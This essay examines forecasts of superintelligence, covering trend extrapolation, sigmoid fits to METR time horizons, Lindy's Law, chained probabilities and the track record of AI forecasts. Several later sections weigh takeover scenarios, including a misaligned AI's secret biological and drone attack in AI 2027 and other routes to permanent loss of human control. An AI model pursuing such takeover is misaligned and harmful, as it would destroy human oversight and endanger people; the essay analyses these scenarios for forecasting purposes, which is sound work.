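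Fading growth never comes near the limits that Karnofsky calculates, so it wouldn't require fitting multiple economies inside an atom. If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate halves every century, the economy levels off at less than 20 times its present size. Karnofsky accepts that growth might fall gradually and never recover, but he thinks this would be remarkable too. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says we would then be living at the tail end of the fastest economic growth there will ever be. Vinding agrees, and calls the present "an extremely special time" even if growth is about to fade.

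They are both right about that, but fading growth is still less strange than an explosion. The last two centuries of rapid growth have already happened, so a forecaster can't count them against one future and not the other. She has to compare what must still happen in each. For growth to fade, a decline that began in the 1960s has to continue, whereas an explosion requires the world economy to grow many times faster than it ever has. Before looking at any evidence about AI, it is therefore reasonable to think fading growth more likely.

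Superintelligence could still arrive even if economic growth stayed modest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* doubts that growth in national income can rise far above 3% a year, because an economy 30 times larger would need more of the resources we now use than the world has. It still predicts an "intelligence explosion" and faster scientific progress. Vinding's evidence therefore counts more against scenarios in which output doubles every year than against a forecast only that AI will exceed the best humans.

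### Comparing two strange futures

Karnofsky's argument works best against a person who rejects superintelligence because it is wild but never says what she expects instead. If she expects 2% growth for as long as civilisation lasts, she expects something close to impossible. If she expects growth to fade, she has a serious alternative, but she has to defend it with evidence such as Vinding's, not by claiming that it is normal. People who expect explosive growth also need evidence, because the fact that stagnation would be remarkable too doesn't make an explosion more likely.

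The futures should be compared by how probable they are. Suppose a forecaster considers only two, fading growth and an explosion led by AI this century, and thinks fading is ten times as likely before she looks at AI. She then decides that the recent speed-up in AI research is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is if growth is going to fade. Her odds fall to two to one in favour of fading, so she should give the explosion a probability of one third. The explosion may seem as wild to her as it did before, but to justify a lower probability she would have to show that one of her two estimates was wrong.

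## How fast a trend loses authority with distance

Forecasters on every side trust a trend more for next year than for ten years from now, but they disagree about how quickly that trust should fall and how to adjust their forecasts as it does. They could predict less progress than the trend shows, or keep the same central forecast and widen the range around it. People who find superintelligence implausible tend to predict less progress, but the history of other technologies mostly supports widening the range.

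### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extension on historical data. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. At each point in these records, they extended the average rate of change over the previous five years and compared the result with the costs that followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

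In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year sets the technology back for good. A forecast τ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next τ years add up, and if each has variance K², their sum has variance K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the steady rate from only m past steps, so her estimate has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies that rate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together these give

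variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The typical error is the square root of the variance. METR's record of time horizons starts with models from 2019, so m is about seven. The table shows how the typical error grows, given seven years of data.

| Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/7 | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4.29 | 1.9 times |
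| 5 | 8.57 | 2.7 times |
| 7 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| 14 | 42 | 6.1 times |

A trend becomes less reliable gradually as it is extended further ahead, with no point at which it suddenly becomes worthless. Over short distances, shocks cause most of the error, which grows with the square root of the distance. Beyond seven years, misjudging the trend's rate causes more of the error than shocks do, and the error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

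In the historical data, errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, out to 20 years. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. With their correction, the typical error at seven years is about 4.6 times the error at one year, instead of 3.5 times.

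They also checked whether the forecasts were too optimistic. Over long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been due to chance. Beyond 11 years, they found some evidence of a real bias, based on fewer technologies.

Their choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They kept only technologies that had improved over the whole record, which excluded nuclear power because its costs had risen. Somebody forecasting in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. But several of the 53 they kept had trends that changed abruptly, and the errors reflect those changes.

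Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with yearly shocks roughly three quarters the size of the yearly improvement. A forecast seven years ahead, based on seven years of data and their correction for runs of good and bad years, therefore has a typical error of about 3.7 years' worth of progress. In those seven years, about two thirds of such technologies should make between three and eleven years' worth of progress at the old rate, with seven still in the middle of the range.

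Applying this to AI is itself an extrapolation. The fastest improvement in the data was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year, while METR's recent trend multiplies time horizons by about ten each year. Task length is also measured in a less stable unit than electricity, for which a kilowatt-hour was the same in 1960 as in 2010. An hour may not mean the same in a 10-hour task as in a 1,000-hour one. Cotra argues that people rarely do a year-long project as one task and usually split it into pieces of a few weeks. If every long project can be divided that way, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and the trend line would badly underestimate it. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

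Knowing more about what drives a trend may not shrink the errors much. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecast a product's cost from its cumulative production instead of from the date. These forecasts were only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

### Which years to extend

Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. A longer record helps if the underlying rate stays the same. But METR's time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, so AI's rate hasn't stayed the same.

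Under the formula, using just the three years of data since the start of 2024, instead of seven years of data, makes the typical error of a forecast seven years ahead only about 30% larger. The choice of period changes the central forecast far more, because the faster rate soon leads to much longer horizons. The formula assumes one constant rate, so it leaves out the largest uncertainty in forecasting AI.

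Recent changes in the rate have mostly been upward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because they can check answers automatically. It found none on another test, WeirdML V2, but there was too little early data to reliably detect a change. A forecaster who extends the faster trend to all intellectual work is therefore extrapolating to subjects the data doesn't cover, as well as to later dates.

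### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Many sceptics argue that an exponential trend will turn out to be a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. They are right that the trend must level off eventually, but the early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about where it will do so.

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, with a ceiling of C:

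h(t) = C / (1 + (C − 1) × 2^(−t))

In the early years, the second term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the C in the numerator nearly cancels the C in the denominator. This leaves h(t) ≈ 2^t whatever the ceiling is. The table compares two ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
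| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 |

After seven years the curves differ by about 11%, and METR's measurements aren't precise enough to show a gap that small. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons more than earlier models', and the correction lowered some recent scores by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate itself could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

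METR rejects sigmoids for its own data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and warns that fitting one to only the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The lack of slowing rules out a nearby ceiling. In the example, a ceiling of 200 would have held the quantity to 78 by year seven, noticeably below the trend's 128. But the lack of slowing can't distinguish a ceiling of a thousand from one of a million.

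The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem in real measurements. One of its four curves levels off and almost never reaches a horizon of one month, though it fits about as well as the others. The average dates when the other three reach one month span ten months, from November 2027 to September 2028. Their average dates for reaching 125 years span 31 months, from December 2029 to July 2032. The reanalysis also includes a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the one implied by the analyst's starting assumptions.

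### The Wharton forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before, fell on 6 June 2025.

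A sigmoid of this kind is always halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed scores that summer of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore level off at twice those scores, between about three and four hours.

METR had already published a higher score in December 2025, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about five hours, but the Wharton team's data ended with a model from November. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the Wharton paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the bottom of that estimate's wide interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the new tasks are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

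The curve went wrong partly because of how the team measured its fit. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at 8 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error. A curve that puts GPT-5 at 150 minutes instead of 137 is wrong by only 9% but adds 169. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models, and over a single year an exponential, a straight line and the middle of a sigmoid look much alike. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's curve is unfair for this reason.

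Their second model multiplies base ability by the gain from reasoning, which means training an AI to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the model predicted that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

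The result for Opus 4.6 alone didn't refute this version, because METR's older trend implied a horizon of around seven hours for February 2026, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But in November, four months after the curves should have diverged, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. Four months is a short test, but the second forecast also looks too low so far.

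The two-part model does explain how a series of technologies that each level off can produce a long exponential. Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. When propellers reached their limit, jets took over, and the record rose to about 3,500 km/h, where it stopped because nobody would pay for the next kind of engine. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids spaced out in time keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On their account, AI progress will continue only if researchers find something else as useful as reasoning, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't show whether they will.

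That point still holds even though the forecast failed. The team said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed the fragility well enough, but their own curve was at least as fragile as an exponential one.

### The Lindy argument

Alexander uses the Wharton curve as his main example of a common mistake, in which forecasters know that a trend must end and assume it will end around the time they make the forecast. He says others did this with falling birth rates and solar power. He thinks the best remedy is to understand the process behind the trend. For example, someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow down.

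For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think it as likely as not to erupt within the next ten minutes. If the sign said 100,000 years, she shouldn't expect an eruption that afternoon.

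The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted t years and will end within another s years, its whole life is shorter than t + s, so more than t/(t + s) of it has passed. The chance of that is

P(ends within s years) = 1 − t / (t + s)

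Alexander counts seven years from 2019, when most people date the start of the present era of AI. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within seven more years is 1 − 7/14, or exactly 50%. (He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The average is infinite under this rule, because the small chances of extremely long lives add up without limit.)

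The chance that the trend ends within two years depends heavily on its start date. If it began in 2017, a date Alexander also mentions, the chance is 18%. But he says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's faster doubling began in 2024, so it has lasted at most three years, which gives a chance of at least 40%. If we count from the speed-up at Anthropic in October 2025, the chance is more than 60%.

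These higher figures support a sceptic less than they seem to, because a trend "ends" here whenever its pace changes, and the last two changes made it faster. Even a slowdown might only delay a milestone. If horizons start at 16 hours and double every 3.6 months, they reach a work-year in a little over two years. If the doubling time returns to seven months after the first year, they reach it about a year later.

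It is also doubtful that we are observing AI's trend at a random moment in its life, as Lindy's Law assumes. A walker might pass a geyser at any time, but people started watching AI closely because its results had become impressive. The law's estimate of how long a trend will last is too long if people usually notice such trends near their end and too short if they usually notice them near the start, and nobody knows which is true of AI.

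A sceptic can use the rule too. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, so the rule puts the chance of that pattern ending within seven years at 7/207, or about 3%. It also gives AI's trend a 50% chance of lasting those seven years. Anyone who thinks seven more years of the AI trend would certainly end that pattern of economic growth can't accept both figures. Because the rule uses only a trend's age, it gives contradictory answers when two trends of different ages conflict.

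Alexander offers it only as a default for people who decline to model AI progress. Under that default, it is fair to ask anyone who is confident that the trend is about to stop for further evidence, since the trend's age alone doesn't support much confidence that it will stop soon or that it will last. By this default, the trend since 2019 has a 58% chance of lasting five more years, and the faster trend since 2024 has at most a 38% chance.

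### Wider intervals, with the same centre

The further ahead a forecast looks, the more it can err in either direction. Random shocks can speed a technology up or slow it down, and a forecaster who estimates a rate from a few years of data may get it too low or too high. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias towards slower progress, which is the only evidence here for lowering the centre of a forecast because of distance alone. That bias becomes clear only in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, which is further than the disputed dates for superintelligence.

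AI progress has recently exceeded the ranges forecasters gave for it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March she expected more than 100 hours. She had based her January range on the long-run trend, adjusted slightly upward, and seven weeks later it was already too narrow.

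Widening a forecast's range of uncertainty can raise or lower the chance it gives of superintelligence by a given date. Suppose one forecaster's median estimate for its arrival is ten years from now and another's is three. Both first assume a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, then decide that a factor of two is more realistic. The table shows how their probabilities change if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

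| Median arrival | Chance within five years, typical error of 1.5 times | Chance within five years, typical error of 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years away | 4% | 16% |
| Three years away | 90% | 77% |

The second forecaster becomes less confident that superintelligence will arrive within five years, as a sceptic would want. But the first forecaster, who is more sceptical, has to almost quadruple the probability she gives to its arriving that soon. If she says nobody can foresee AI ten years ahead, she can't also be nearly certain that superintelligence won't arrive within five. To move her median later, she needs a reason to expect slower progress, such as a shortage of electricity or chips.

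## Whether added detail explains the loss of credibility

A scenario that reaches further into the future usually contains more events, all of which have to happen for the scenario to be right. That might explain why some people who accept the opening of *AI 2027* stop believing it before the end, even if they expect the trends behind it to continue.

The product rule of probability shows how fast conditions add up:

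P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. If each step in a ten-step story has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 12%.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although any year that fits the longer description also fits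 the shorter one.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, this happens because a combination of events can be more representative than one of its parts, meaning that it better matches what people expect. A suspension of relations seems odd on its own but makes sense after an invasion. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so the group that saw only the suspension can't have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion.

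A kinder reading of the forecasters' answers is that the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the longer question gave the second group a good reason to expect a crisis. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low. A detailed AI scenario can likewise give a reader good reason to raise her estimate, by describing a route to superintelligence that she had overlooked. But she should then raise her estimate for superintelligence in general by at least as much as her estimate for that scenario.

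The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, according to *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A reader of *AI 2027* could apply this by imagining 100 possible futures and asking in how many the entire story happens.

The experiment makes the loss of credibility harder to explain, because added detail tends to make a story feel more plausible even though it makes the story less probable. The number of events in *AI 2027* therefore shouldn't make readers doubt it. If they find the ending implausible, they are probably reacting to the particular events in it.

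### Ten steps to 2043

Some critics apply the product rule deliberately. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) submitted *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to a contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They broke the forecast into ten steps, estimated the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. They also did the same for 2100.

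| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
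| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The lowest figure is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. They expected chips to become at most about a hundred times cheaper to use. To reach $25 an hour, AI would have to use at most roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation.

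Their 0.4% forecast is for transformative AGI, which is more demanding than superintelligence. They define it as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less and on a large scale, and they explicitly exclude "expensive superhuman AGI". Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, their probabilities multiply to about 9%, though superintelligence might need further steps that they don't list.

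By late 2026 the two software steps look much more likely than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing from the algorithms, and that machines might need the 20 to 30 years of trial and error that people need to learn skilled work. Claude Opus 4.6 can do many software tasks that take skilled people hours, and it didn't take decades to train. Their worry about training time still applies to work with slow feedback. They give the example of an AI chef, which can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can.

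The cost step also looks more achievable. At the top of their range, one AI worker would need about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, which it couldn't do if each copy needed anywhere near that many. Desk work, at least, seems to take far less computation than their upper estimate.

There is less reason to revise the physical steps. One analysis calculated that the world might need 40 million robots a year, and METR's coffee-making result suggests that AI is far from ready to control them. It also estimated that AI chip production might have to reach between 70,000 and 200 million silicon wafers a year, compared with about 20,000 for Nvidia in early 2023. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

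Deliberate delay has become a more serious possibility. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario by several of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments followed that plan, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast for 2043 could be right even if they were wrong about the technology.

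They were least prepared for AI speeding up its own development before it was cheap or fully general. They thought this unlikely, mainly because steam engines, electricity and computer-aided chip design had all helped to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. METR's investigation of Anthropic is evidence against this view, though the speed-up it found falls well short of that.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

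Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps will give a small number, so the method may look rigged. Yudkowsky calls misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. When Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

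Silver mistakenly treated the later stages as coin tosses even after Trump had survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. The correct probability for each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to imagine when they think the first step is unlikely.

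They also avoid high probabilities because they sound overconfident. The markets' figure for Trump was roughly what someone would get from an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, according to the reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*. A cautious forecaster might hesitate to write down either number. Over ten steps that caution has a large effect:

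| Chance given to each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

Ignoring correlation can cause errors just as large. Suppose ten abilities each have a 90% chance of emerging from current training methods. If they are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 35%. But suppose there is an 80% chance that the methods work very generally, and that each ability then has a 99% chance of emerging. If the methods don't work that generally, each has a 54% chance. Each ability still has a 90% chance overall (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54%), but the chance of getting all ten is now 72%.

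It is unfair to accuse Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of a simple trick. They knew about the fallacy and discussed Silver's forecast. They made their steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and they used conditional probabilities, for instance by raising the risk of war if one country is close to AGI. Their 41% estimate for 2100 shows that the method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

Their estimates do have a problem with timing. A step that happens "by 2043" might happen in 2028 or 2042, and an early success makes the later steps much easier. They assumed success would probably come near the end of the period, and advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower the estimated risks of derailment.

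Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 gives the two software steps 90% and 80%, gives the cost step 60%, and leaves the other seven unchanged. The total rises from 0.4% to about 4.5%. But if those three steps come early, there is more time to build robots and chip factories, and less time in which a war or a pandemic could intervene. If she accounts for this by raising the robot and chip steps to 80% each and halving all five risks of derailment, she gets about 18%, four times the previous total. These inputs are only illustrative, but none of them is extreme.

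The product rule is sound. Someone who objects to a chain of probabilities should say which step's probability is too low, which steps are correlated, or which route to the outcome is missing, rather than just call the chain a fallacy.

### The ending of AI 2027

Kaveh (2026), a physicist who writes science fiction, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he objects to a later part of the story, the AI's attack with biological weapons and drones in the "race" ending. In the passage that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the biological weapons spread unnoticed until the AI triggers them with a chemical spray.

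Kaveh thinks such scenarios treat the physical world as something an AI can hack like a computer. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and he considers it impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing. He also complains that these scenarios have tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies.

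His doubt therefore comes from too little detail. A short passage can depend on as many conditions as a long one, and the product rule applies whether or not the writer lists them. For this ending to happen, the pathogens have to spread without causing noticeable illness, every laboratory has to miss them until it is too late, the trigger has to work almost everywhere, and the machines have to keep their own power stations and factories running afterwards. A reader who fills in those steps may reasonably believe the ending less than she did when she skimmed it.

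In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (the singularity is nearer, 2026), an engineer whose company sells a device about as complex as a phone makes a similar case. Suppliers send the wrong part, cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months no matter how intelligent the customer is.

Delays like these count more against the date than against the ending. In *AI 2027* the AI builds up its industry before it attacks. If that took six years from 2028 instead of two, the attack would move from 2030 to 2034. People would have more chances to notice and intervene, but they might still fail to do so. Kaveh's point about secrecy is more damaging, because the attack fails if people discover it early, whatever the year.

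He also rejects a common comparison with chess, in which a player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the comparison is weaker than it seems, even in chess. They estimate that the chess program AlphaZero is rated about 3,500 but would play at about 1,500 without its queen, and so would reliably lose to a grandmaster rated 2,500. Greater intelligence doesn't make up for every disadvantage. How far this applies to an AI depends on how much control people have already given it, since one that runs factories and weapons wouldn't start at such a disadvantage.

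### Several routes to the same outcome

*AI 2040* describes the prediction of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The biological attack is one way to reach this broad class of outcomes. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, makes a similarly broad forecast. He gives perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war.

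Suppose that superintelligence exists and that there are four independent routes to a permanent loss of control by most of humanity. A secret attack has a 5% chance, and so does a takeover through armed forces that depend on AI. A small group using AI to seize power has a 10% chance, and so does a gradual handover of decisions that people later can't reverse. The chance that at least one of these happens is

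1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

| What a reader comes to believe | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| The original estimates | 27% |
| A secret attack is impossible | 23% |
| A secret attack and a military takeover are both impossible | 19% |
| Every route is half as likely | 14% |

If Kaveh convinces her completely about the secret attack, her estimate falls by only four percentage points. If she also accepts Steckler's (2026) doubts about the military route, in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, it falls by another four. Neither argument gives her much evidence about whether a small group of people could seize power. Franzen, who isn't worried that AI will kill everyone, is more worried about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

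Listing routes can mislead as easily as listing steps. Adding the four chances gives 30%, which is slightly too high because more than one route could succeed. Adding twenty routes at 10% each gives an impossible 200%. The correct figure is 88% if the routes are independent, and lower if they share a weakness. An advocate can therefore make almost any disaster look likely by inventing more routes and giving each a modest-sounding 10%.

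Doubt about the ending is even weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a reader gives its arrival by some date a 40% chance and expects a secret attack to follow in 5% of those cases. If she then rules out the attack entirely, her probability for superintelligence should fall only to 39%. If she had expected an attack in 90% of those cases, it would fall to 6%. She could also keep the 40% and decide, as Kaveh does, that the assumed link between superintelligence and an attack was wrong.

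A doubt about a step that every route shares counts against all of the routes. If a shortage of chips halved the chance of superintelligence, it would also halve the chance of losing control to it by each of the four routes, and by any route that nobody has thought of yet. Showing that drones couldn't find every survivor would affect only one of the four.

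## The record of forecasts that seemed too extreme

When a trend points to something hard to believe, some forecasters extend it anyway and others predict that it will soon return towards normal. In AI, those who extended the trend have mostly been more accurate in recent years. Outside AI, both approaches have failed embarrassingly, and a single graph from the 1950s led to both a brilliant forecast and a ridiculous one.

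### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

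In one question, forecasters predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In three other questions, forecasters predicted how well AI would score on standard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

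| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The product of the experts' probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the four results were independent, but the same advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. On any single question, the experts gave the actual result only two to four times the probability the superforecasters did, which is closer to the weight this comparison deserves. Like the superforecasters, the experts put most of their probability on outcomes that didn't happen.

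Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts' greater optimism made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

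Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. Both believers in trends and sceptics can therefore cite this result. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. The post *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

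| Year in the story | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected in a story where each year builds on the one before. The grades are rough because the grader spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several after showing them to Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The grader thought the technical predictions were generally better than the ones about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI.

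Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's story with him. Kokotajlo had foreseen that AI would work better if it wrote notes to itself before answering, and that developers would then combine several AIs into "bureaucracies", much like today's teams of agents. But he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and it got worse. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda to split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026.

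Some events happened earlier than Daniel Kokotajlo predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while he had predicted mid-2024, and that an AI first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, while he had predicted 2025.

Collier finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, and asked Kokotajlo how far his forecasting record should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He said the later story may be harder to get right because it contains more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion. The 2021 predictions that came true concern years when people still did most AI research, so they can't show what happens once AI does it.

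Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can now be checked as well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and expressed each result as a pace of progress, where 100% means that AI advanced as fast as in the scenario. They put the overall pace at roughly 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

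AI 2027's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's model, but at only 66% of the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

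They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. Their story was too fast, as a sceptic would expect, but an error of that size would delay superintelligence by only a year or so.

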